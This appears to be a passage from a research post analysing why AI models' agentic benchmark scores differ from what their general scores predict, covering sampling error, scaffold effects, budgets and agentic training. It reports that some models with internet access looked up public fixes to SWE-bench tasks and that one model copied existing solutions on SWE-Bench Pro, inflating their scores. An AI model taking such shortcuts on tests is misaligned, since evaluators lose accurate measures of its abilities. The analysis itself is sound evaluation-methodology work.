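The closed model is now the one that scores below the fitted line, and an open-weight model from Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, scores above it by the same amount. Both gaps are uncertain because the line is fitted to only 13 releases, and each one affects it.

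They are also hard to check because Artificial Analysis no longer lists an Agentic Index among its indices. On 16 June, however, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave MiniMax-M3 a general score of 44 on version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index, close to the 45.4 in the post. Some of the difference may come from version 4.1.1, which introduced new grading models in August.

The two indices probably share tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index gave a 34% weight to an Agents category made up of GDPval-AA, a set of office tasks, and τ³-Banking, in which the model works as a bank's customer-service agent. If the Agentic Index consisted of the same tests with the same relative weights, each extra point on it would raise the Intelligence Index by 0.34 and the predicted agentic score by 1.2 × 0.34, or 0.41. The residual would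 therefore rise by only 0.59, and GPT-6 Astra would have needed about 9.5 more agentic points to reach the line, not 5.6.

On the same assumption, the models' scores on the other 66% of the Intelligence Index were about 66 for GPT-6 Astra and 57 for GLM-5.3-Flash. The overlap had reduced that 9-point lead to 3.7 points on the full index. The remaining 66% still includes at least one agentic test, Terminal-Bench, which has a weight of 16% and which Artificial Analysis counted as coding.

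### Why GPT-6 Astra fell short

GPT-6 Astra's low Agentic Index seems to come largely from GDPval-AA, in which models produce finished files, such as reports and spreadsheets, for tasks from 44 occupations. A panel of other models picks the better of two submissions at a time, and these choices determine an Elo rating. GPT-6 Astra was rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that means the judges would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's work about 56% of the time.

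GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It may have stopped before the work was as good as it could have made it. Stopping early is a fault in an agent, but it is different from being unable to do the work, and a different effort setting might change it.

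GPT-6 Astra also led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which uses automatic tests instead of judges. Artificial Analysis gave it 59.1%, compared with 52.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 39.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At its release, GPT-6 Astra was roughly level with Claude Opus 5 on a separate Coding Agent Index, according to an analysis carried by OODA Loop.

GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in general score grew as Artificial Analysis changed its tests, although GPT-6 Astra itself had not changed. OODA Loop describes the two models' performance as similar on version 4.1.1. GPT-6 Astra was 4 points ahead on version 4.2, released a day after the model, and 6 points ahead on version 4.3, a few days later. Version 4.2 halved the weight of GDPval-AA to 10% and added AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects on which GPT-6 Astra clearly beat GPT-5.6 Sol.

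*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, a very long agentic task, without help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done better on GDPval-AA, never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, the result shows that GPT-6 Astra can keep working towards a goal over many steps, so its negative residual on the Agentic Index is better evidence about office tasks than about agentic work as a whole.

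### Public and unpublished tasks

CAISI and Artificial Analysis also relied to different degrees on tests that developers could have seen. On 3 September, private tests made up about 20% of the Intelligence Index, and none of its three agentic tests was private. PortBench is unpublished, so no developer could have trained or tuned a model on its tasks.

DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek could choose which results to report. Leaving out a model's worst results makes it look better even if nobody has tuned it to the remaining tests.

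Three benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report show the lag most clearly:

| Benchmark | Agentic? | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | yes | no | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | yes | yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | no | no | 46% | 63% | 79% |

A lack of agentic skill can't explain DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on ARC-AGI-2, which is not an agentic test. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, so the model's result there can't be due to the test being kept secret. But all three tests are hard, and no model in the table reaches 80% on any of them. The simplest explanation is that the model is less capable overall than its results on easier or more familiar tests suggest.

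If GLM-5.2 owed its SWE-bench Verified score to familiarity with public tasks, it should fall further behind on PortBench. Odds are a fairer way to check this than percentage points, in which the same advantage looks smaller near the maximum. A score of 75% corresponds to odds of 3, since the model passes three times as much as it fails. This table divides other models' odds by GLM-5.2's:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
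|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.8 | 5.6 |

GLM-5.2 trails Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 19 on PortBench, which is unpublished, but the larger gap does not mean it is further behind on PortBench. It does fall much further behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview there. But Claude Opus 4.8 also loses ground to GPT-5.5, leading it by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and trailing it by 17 on PortBench. If losing ground in this way is a sign of tuning to public tests, it is not limited to open-weight models.

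Another possible reason is that the benchmarks test different kinds of work. PortBench requires the model to write a whole program that matches the original's behavior in every detail, while SWE-bench Verified tasks are typically small fixes. GPT-5.5 could be better at writing whole programs even if nobody tuned Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2 for small fixes.

Artificial Analysis has used more private tests in later versions of its Intelligence Index, partly to stop developers from gaming the scores. By October, it had built most of version 5 on private data (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its model pages *GPT-6 Astra*, *GLM-5.3-Flash* and *MiniMax-M3* give version 5 scores.

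| | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of agentic tests | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Weight of private tests | about 20% | 45% | more than half |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | 57 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 57.5 | 42 | 28 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.4 | not given | 19 |

As Artificial Analysis revised its tests, GLM-5.3-Flash went from 3.7 points behind GPT-6 Astra to 11 and then 29. The gap tripled in the first revision even though agentic tests carried less weight, so a greater emphasis on agentic work can't explain that increase. The new tests were both more private and harder. Artificial Analysis had dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond and replaced an easier version of Terminal-Bench with Terminal-Bench 4.0. Because privacy and difficulty increased together, the total scores can't separate their effects.

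In September, GLM-5.3-Flash scored higher on an agentic index than its general score predicted. That result is in doubt because the index's tests were public and the model's general score dropped sharply when the tests changed. Checking whether it is still a better agent than predicted would require fitting a new line to scores from the new tests.

The open-weight model GLM-5.3, the larger relative of GLM-5.3-Flash, did better on one private agentic test than a line through the two indices would predict. The test, AutomationBench-AA, has 657 tasks in which the model handles business processes across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. GLM-5.3 scored 62.2%, behind GPT-6 Astra at 68.5% and Grok 4.6 at 66.7% but ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 60%, even though GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the Intelligence Index as a whole.

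That score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, unless the model broke one of the rules. Even GPT-6 Astra completed every objective on only 41.6% of the tasks, so a model could score well while leaving many of them unfinished. The tasks are also a held-out part of a benchmark whose code Zapier, an automation company, has made public. Developers may have prepared their models on similar workflows without seeing the hidden ones, which would have been harder to do for PortBench.

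## How much of a residual comes from the test rather than the model?

Residuals of five or six points, such as those of GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3-Flash on the Agentic Index, can come from luck, the scaffold, limits on how long a model may work, or faulty scores.

### Sampling error

If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a score of 75% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, that is 1.9 points. For the same score on the 40 Cybench tasks that CAISI used, it is 6.8 points.

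When two models attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one passes and the other fails affect the difference between their scores. If the scores are close and the models' results differ on a share d of the n tasks, the standard error of the difference is about the square root of d/n. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the results of two models in the same scaffold typically differed on 26% of SWE-bench Verified's 45 hardest tasks.

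| Standard error (points) | 500 tasks | 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One score of 75% | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| Difference between two models, if their results are unrelated | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| Difference between two models that disagree on 26% of tasks | 2.3 | 8.1 |

A difference has to be about twice its standard error to be convincing, so a five-point difference is borderline on a test with 500 tasks and very weak evidence on one with 40.

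Part of this error comes from which tasks the benchmark includes, and part from chance differences between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the second part by running each agent ten times on all 500 tasks. The standard deviation between runs of the same agent was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random.

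Small differences early in a run can decide its outcome. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

If an agent scores 75% on 500 tasks and its score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, this run-to-run variation accounts for about 60% of the score's variance. Averaging many runs would reduce the standard error from 1.9 points to about 1.2, but no further, because every run uses the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a five-point difference between two agents takes two runs of each, a two-point difference takes nine, and a one-point difference takes 36.

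### Splitting an agent's ability into model and scaffold

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used item response theory to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Their data are public records of which agents solved which tasks on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a benchmark on making programs faster. Their equation is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m + s − b)))

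Here m is the model's ability, s is the scaffold's ability and b is the task's difficulty. For example, a model with an ability of 2.0 in a scaffold with an ability of 0.5 has a 75% chance of solving a task of difficulty 1.4. In a scaffold with an ability of −0.5, its chance falls to 52%. Ge and colleagues' ability estimates for two scaffolds, OpenHands CodeAct 2.1 and mini-SWE-agent, are also about 1.0 apart.

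They tested the equation on combinations of model and scaffold that were missing from the fitted data, although each model and each scaffold appeared there in other combinations. They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
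|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate only | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model and scaffold abilities added | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Standard fit that includes the tested results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The equation predicts nearly as well as a fit that used the actual results. But the simple prediction in the first row doesn't depend on which agent is attempting the task, so much of the improvement over it probably comes from knowing the model rather than the scaffold.

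The equation is also too imprecise to correct an individual residual. For 30 unseen combinations on SWE-bench Verified, the predicted ability was off by 0.79 on average. On a task with a true 75% chance of success, an error of that size would give a prediction of 58% or 87%. Many scaffold estimates are weak because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once. If that one appearance is with a strong model, the scaffold's estimate tends to include some of the model's ability.

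Residuals depend most on how much better a scaffold suits some models than others, which the equation leaves out. If a scaffold raises every model's score by six points, the fitted line also rises by six points and the residuals stay the same. A scaffold creates a residual only if it suits some models better than others, or if different models ran in different scaffolds. Ge and colleagues assume that a scaffold adds the same ability to every model. A version that let the scaffold's effect vary by model predicted no better, but on Terminal-Bench 2.0 the average model appeared with only about three scaffolds, too few for a strong test. Ge and colleagues also warn that the assumption may fail as developers train models together with particular scaffolds.

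### Measured scaffold effects

The choice of scaffold can change the gap between two models' scores. In Bjarnason and colleagues' own minimal scaffold, Mistral's Devstral-2 scored 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified, about 32 points more than DeepSWE-preview. In R2E-Gym, the scaffold used to train DeepSWE-preview, Devstral-2 scored 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview 34.4%. Devstral-2 would therefore look like an exceptional agent only in the minimal scaffold.

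Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* also reports large swings on SWE-bench Verified, though smaller than Devstral-2's. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on customer-service tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. The table gives the difference between each model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds.

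| Model | Tasks | Swing (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 500 | 28.6 | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 26.7 | *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | up to 15 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | up to 11 | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3.8-27B | about 445 | 9.2 | Liu and Han |
| Inkling | 642 | 7.5 | Dan and colleagues |
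| Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 | 2.0 | Liu and Han |
| Kimi K3 | 642 | 1.7 | Dan and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | 642 | 0.9 | Dan and colleagues |

The GPT-4o result is weak evidence, because each of the 15 tasks is worth 6.7 points and luck in a single attempt could move the score by about 13. The swings at the bottom of the table are small partly because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 passed at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a scaffold to help.

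Some large score differences come from how well someone connected a scaffold to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. They avoided this problem by using three working products, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, with seven models. They also repeated identical runs to see how much scores vary by chance.

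In a typical comparison on the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Without repeated runs, chance can look like a scaffold effect. In the first run on the larger set of about 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

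No scaffold was best for every model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. Across the four models run on the larger set, a model's score in one scaffold typically differed by about 2.4 points from what the model's average and the scaffold's average would predict, after allowing for luck. Qwen3.8-27B's poor results in OpenCode account for a good part of that figure.

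More tasks don't remove this kind of error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how reliably benchmarks rank models, using nearly 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks. In simplified notation, their formula is:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance due to models suiting some tasks better than others, S is the same for scaffolds, and R is the rest. There are t tasks and s scaffolds. With unlimited tasks, T/t and R/(t × s) shrink to zero but S/s does not. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

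Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models alone. These estimates are rough because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds. They still suggest that a residual may come more from the combination of model and scaffold than from the model.

Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) have so far published only the design of *SkillBuffBench*, which should eventually provide a larger test. They plan to run eleven models in each of four scaffolds, with and without "skills" (folders of written instructions that an agent can load when it needs them). They cite an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, in which hand-picked skills raised the average score by 16.6 points. That gain comes from extra instructions rather than a change of scaffold, but leaderboards that allow such instructions could produce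 residuals of that size.

### Effort and budget

A model may fail a task because it runs out of time, tokens or money. A larger budget changes its residual by the gain in its agentic score minus the gain in its predicted score. For example, if each point of general score predicts two agentic points, and a larger budget adds six points to the agentic score and one to the general score, the predicted score rises by two and the residual rises by four.

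The largest gains come from extra attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in one attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. Devstral-2 went from 63.5% to 76.2%. The five-attempt figures are upper limits on what an agent could achieve in practice, because it would have to recognise which attempt had worked. Knowledge tests don't offer a fair comparison on this measure, because five random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 76% of the time.

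Lifting a limit within a single attempt seems to add less. OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when it reaches the maximum length of one response. 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han raised the limit and repeated the 73 affected tasks. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, a gain that equals about 1.5 points on the whole set and could be due to chance. Dan and colleagues gave agents 50 minutes per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that limit on 78 of 642 tasks, but its unfinished work still passed on 65 of them, so the limit can have lowered its score by at most 2 points.

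Using more text doesn't by itself produce better results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in two scaffolds. The model scored 52.1% in the scaffold where it read 257 million tokens and 57.8% in the one where it read 4 million. In Dan and colleagues' tests, typical failed runs produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as typical successful ones, so much of a larger budget would go to attempts that fail anyway.

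None of these studies measured knowledge scores at the larger budget, so they can't show whether those scores would have risen as much. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a knowledge test, varied from 74% to 80% depending on the test settings. A fair comparison would run agent and knowledge tests at several effort levels and recalculate the residual at each. It would also show how much METR's medium effort setting contributed to the OpenAI models' residuals in the time-horizon regression.

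### Looked-up answers and faulty marking

Fixes for the problems in SWE-bench Verified are public, so an agent with internet access can sometimes look one up instead of solving the problem. When CAISI searched its records in November 2025, it found that o3 had done this in 2 of 498 tasks and the four other models it checked in none. Two tasks are worth 0.4 points, too little to matter for a residual.

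Newer models have looked up fixes far more often. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models with internet access did so in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), compared with 4 of 445 for Claude models. Attempts that used a looked-up fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the internet. If the tasks in both groups were equally hard, looking up fixes added about 18 points to the DeepSeek and Qwen models' scores. This gain would hide a weakness in these models rather than create the negative residuals found for open-weight models. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked internet access for the runs described above.

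Dan and colleagues describe a similar case on the original SWE-Bench Pro. A leading model had copied existing solutions on 351 of the tasks it passed. When it could no longer access those solutions, it passed only 237 of the 351. The 114 lost passes amount to about 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark.

Faulty marking can push a residual the other way. Dan and colleagues had to repair or remove 480 of those 731 tasks, often because the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. One fault in the marking program had wrongly failed 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. Such faults lower strong models' scores more, because strong models produce more correct solutions that can be wrongly failed. A strong model could then fall below the line even if it is at least as good an agent as its general score predicts.

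### Selective reporting

Developers' choices about which results to publish can distort the general score used to predict agentic performance. Suppose a model's results on eight benchmarks imply ECI values that vary around its true level with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer publishes only the best four, their average will be about 2.2 points too high. If each ECI point predicts two agentic points, the predicted agentic score would be 4.4 points too high, and a model that performs as its true ECI predicts would appear to fall short.

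Item response theory doesn't correct this, because it assumes that whether a score is missing doesn't depend on how good it would have been.

If developers publish an agentic score only when it is good, models with poor scores drop out of the comparison. This raises the line that predicts agentic scores from general ones, so the remaining models look more ordinary than they are.

These examples probably exaggerate the bias in the ECI. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs several of them itself, including GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, and takes the rest from outside leaderboards. The size of the bias is hard to measure because outsiders can't count results that developers never published.

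Outside testers can check published results. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes reproducing OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That supports the published scores but doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would do as well in another scaffold.

### An error budget for five points

Independent random errors combine by adding their squares and taking the square root. The table applies this to a model that scores about 75% on a 500-task benchmark, tested in three ways. All figures are standard errors in points.

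| Source of error | Mixed scaffolds and budgets, one run | Same scaffold and budget, one run | Three scaffolds, three runs in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Luck in the run | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Scaffold | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Effort and budget | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Error in the general score | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Combined | 6.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Chance of a false residual of 5 points or more | 41% | 20% | 10% |

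The scaffold figure of 5.0 corresponds to two scaffolds ten points apart, a gap slightly smaller than the largest swing Epoch AI reports for GPT-5. The 2.4 comes from Liu and Han's four models. The budget figures are rough guesses based on the time and length limits described above. The figure for error in the general score is based on a standard error of about 1.1 ECI points, which matches Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro, converted at the same rate of two agentic points per ECI point.

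The last row gives the chance that a model with no special strength or weakness as an agent would still score at least five points above or below its prediction. With mixed settings, about two in five such models would.

Running every model in the same scaffold removes effects that are equal for all of them, but a model that happens to suit the scaffold keeps its advantage. Averaging over several scaffolds reduces that advantage, and repeating runs reduces the effect of luck. Neither reduces the error in the general score, which is the largest remaining error in the last column. Reducing that error takes more results from non-agentic benchmarks on which the models' scores still differ.

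The table leaves out looked-up answers, faulty marking and selective reporting because they are not random. More runs would reproduce the same bias, and the bias from just one of them can exceed five points. Testers can prevent look-ups by blocking internet access during the test, as Liu and Han did, and as Dan and colleagues did. Finding faulty marking requires people to check the tasks, which took Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers 404 hours. An independent tester can avoid selective reporting by choosing the benchmarks in advance and publishing every result.

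## Does agentic training produce the residuals?

All nine Claude models in the time-horizon regression are above the line, which would rarely happen by chance, although chance can explain a single model being five points away from its prediction. The cause could be a scaffold that happens to suit Claude models, or training, if Anthropic trains its models for agentic work more than other developers do.

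Agentic training produces a residual only if it raises a model's agentic score by more than it raises the score predicted from its general benchmarks. Developers also have to differ in how they train, because an equal gain for every model would raise the fitted line by the same amount and leave the residuals unchanged.

### How developers train a model to act

Agentic training needs tasks that a program can check automatically. Public software projects supply many, as they do for SWE-bench. For most other work, someone has to build an environment, meaning a set of tools and the data they act on. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, describe a way to do this mostly with language models:

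1. They collected 1,174 public repositories of code that connects language models to outside services. A language model rewrote the tools in them as Python functions that run offline, and wrote tests for each function. The researchers dropped tools that kept failing their tests and environments that were too simple, which left 707 environments with 9,488 tools.
2. They mapped which tools depend on which. A refund tool, for instance, might need an order number that only a search tool returns. A language model turned chains of such tools into tasks, each with a user's request, some starting data and a correct sequence of tool calls. Some requests break the environment's rules, and the agent has to refuse them or find a permitted alternative.
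3. One language model played the user and another played the agent.
4. The researchers kept a run only if it left the data in the same state as the correct sequence and included that sequence's calls. Of 12,490 runs, 6,718 passed. The failed runs often skipped a preparatory step, such as looking up information that a later tool needed.

A developer can then train another model to imitate the successful runs. The training makes the model more likely to produce each token the agent wrote, given everything before it in the run. The user's messages and the tools' output serve only as context.

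In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself and the automatic check supplies a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four attempts passes, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.5, and each failed one gets −0.5. Training then makes the successful attempt's tokens more probable and the failed attempts' tokens less probable. If all four pass or all four fail, every reward equals the average and the task has no effect on the model. Reinforcement learning therefore works only on tasks the model already solves some of the time.

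Both methods are usually part of post-training, but agentic training can start earlier, during mid-training. This stage comes between general pre-training and post-training. The model keeps learning to predict the next token, but on text the developer has selected for a purpose, which can include records of agents at work.

### Experiments that change only the training data

The most direct test is to train copies of one base model on different data and compare them. *SPT* (Sun, Li and Cheng, 2026) did this with mid-training on 38,040 public skills, about 348 million tokens. Skills are folders of written instructions that agents can load. Other copies of the same base models got an equal amount of general text or recorded agent runs, or no mid-training. All copies then got the same post-training, either on general instructions or on tool calls.

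The agentic score is the average of four tests of choosing and using tools, and the general score is the average of six tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. The table gives changes in points compared with no mid-training, averaged over five repeats.

| Base model's size (parameters) | Post-training | Agentic: general text | Agentic: agent runs | Agentic: skills | General: skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
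| 1.6 billion | General instructions | +2.6 | +5.0 | +9.1 | −0.32 |
| 1.6 billion | Tool calls | +4.4 | +6.8 | +11.6 | −0.18 |
| 3 billion | General instructions | +3.6 | +5.5 | +13.3 | +0.23 |
| 3 billion | Tool calls | +4.3 | +7.1 | +17.0 | −0.85 |
| 7 billion | General instructions | +3.9 | +14.5 | +19.3 | +0.51 |
| 7 billion | Tool calls | +4.8 | +15.6 | +25.0 | −0.24 |

Skills mid-training raised agentic scores by 9.1 to 25.0 points while general scores hardly changed, so nearly all of the agentic gain would appear as a residual. Without mid-training, the three models with general instruction training scored 58.5, 70.4 and 74.9 on general benchmarks and 12.9, 20.5 and 26.5 on agentic ones. The line through those three points has a slope of about 0.8. With mid-training, the largest model's general score rose by 0.51 points, which predicts an agentic gain of about 0.4 points, but its agentic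 score rose by 19.3.

Extra general text also raised agentic scores by 2.6 to 4.8 points, so that much of the improvement did not come from the skills. The content of the skills accounts for the other 6.5 to 20.1 points.

More agentic data doesn't necessarily produce a larger residual. When Sun and colleagues replaced 70% of the skills with general text, the smallest model's agentic score rose from 22.1 to 38.6. The order of the text also matters. Their method places each supporting file right after the instruction that mentions it, and when the same files were in random order, the score fell from 22.1 to 16.1.

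These gains may partly come from learning the right format. Without mid-training, the smallest model scored below 10% on one of the four tests, and the researchers counted as wrong any answer their program couldn't read. Another test, APTBench, consists of questions about agents' work and doesn't require the model to act. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test long interactive tasks, so their results show that training can make tool-use performance diverge from general scores, but not that it would have the same effect on longer work such as a day's programming.

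Shi and colleagues trained Alibaba's base model Qwen3-8B-Base on runs from their own environments and on three existing collections of tool-use data, using about 7,000 examples from each. The table compares the results with those of Alibaba's own post-trained version, all without a reasoning stage before each action. BFCL tests tool calls over several turns, τ²-Bench simulates customer service, and ACEBench covers various kinds of tool use.

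| Training data | BFCL, basic tasks (%) | τ²-Bench, retail (%) | ACEBench, normal tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ToolACE | 5.0 | 0.0 | 28.3 |
| Nemotron | 35.0 | 25.4 | 52.2 |
| Shi and colleagues' runs | 37.0 | 46.5 | 53.2 |
| Alibaba's post-training | 37.0 | 38.6 | 66.5 |

With the same base model and number of training examples, scores on retail tasks ranged from 0% to 46.5% depending on the data. Existing collections consist mostly of simple look-ups, while Shi and colleagues' tasks more often require changing data and using one tool's output in the next. Training on a thousand of their runs worked as well as training on 3,400 Nemotron examples. The existing collections generally lowered the scores of Qwen3 models that Alibaba had already post-trained, while Shi and colleagues' runs raised them.

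Most of the agentic datasets raised scores on GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, which rely more on reasoning, but all of them lowered scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which rely more on knowledge. After the training, a general score based on MMLU would therefore predict a lower agentic score, which would enlarge the residual, while one based on GSM8K would predict a higher agentic score and shrink it.

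When both models could reason before acting, Alibaba's version scored higher on all ten parts of the three benchmarks than the model trained on Shi and colleagues' runs. A small, well-chosen dataset can match a developer's post-training in one setting without replacing it in general.

### How far small experiments carry

Both experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, and most of their tasks are short. Shi and colleagues' training runs average 5.5 tool calls, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 60 turns per task on Artificial Analysis's office work. An agent on a long task has to notice its own mistakes and keep track of what it has done, and training on a few correct calls gives it little practice at either.

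Frontier models also start from a different point than base models. A base model learns from its first agentic examples what a tool call looks like, which every frontier model has already learned, so further training might add less. However, the effect of skills was 9 to 12 points in the smallest model Sun and colleagues tested and 19 to 25 points in the largest, so it did not shrink with size in that range.

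Neither experiment used reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. Sun and colleagues applied GRPO to a 360-million-parameter model, but with rewards for mathematics and following instructions. After that training, the version whose mid-training included skills scored 11.9 on the four agentic tests, compared with 7.3 for the version mid-trained on general text and 5.0 for the one with no mid-training. An advantage from mid-training can therefore survive later training on other tasks, at least in a very small model.

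DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a comparison at a much larger scale. DeepSeek made R1 from the same base model as the December 2024 version of V3, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming puzzles. R1's ECI is 6.6 points higher than V3's, and the time-horizon regression predicts that a gain of that size would lengthen V3's horizon from 18 minutes to about 46. METR measured R1's horizon at 27 minutes, so the residual fell from +0.38 doublings for V3 to −0.43 for R1.

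Reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning seems to have raised R1's general score more than its ability to finish long tasks. The same thing happened between the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, when the ECI rose by 7.5 points and the residual fell from +0.82 to +0.20. The residuals of two unrelated models typically differ by about 0.8 doublings, so neither case is strong evidence by itself. Still, they suggest that a negative residual can come from doing a lot of other training that raises scores on exam-style benchmarks, not only from neglecting agentic training.

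### Specialised versions of one model

In June 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.7 Code, a version of its Kimi line for long programming jobs. Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 150.5, with an interval of 149.0 to 152.0. The general-purpose Kimi K2.6, released two months earlier, has 151.0, with an interval of 149.4 to 152.6. By general score the two are equal. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) compares them on six benchmarks, with both models in the company's own scaffold:

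| Benchmark | Kind, according to Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K2.7 Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code Bench v2 (in-house) | Coding | 50.9 | 62.0 | +11.1 |
| Program Bench | Coding | 48.3 | 53.6 | +5.3 |
| MLS Bench Lite | Coding | 26.7 | 35.1 | +8.4 |
| Kimi Claw 24/7 Bench (in-house) | Agentic | 42.9 | 46.9 | +4.0 |
| MCP Atlas | Agentic | 69.4 | 76.0 | +6.6 |
| MCP Mark Verified | Agentic | 72.8 | 81.1 | +8.3 |

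All six scores rose, although the ECI predicts a slight fall. The odds of success rose by a factor of about 1.4 on average. With benchmark slopes of 0.08 to 0.21, the range between WeirdML and ARC-AGI, one would expect that improvement from 2 to 4 additional ECI points. On MCP Mark Verified, Kimi K2.7 Code beat Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 76.4 in Anthropic's scaffold and has an ECI about seven points higher.

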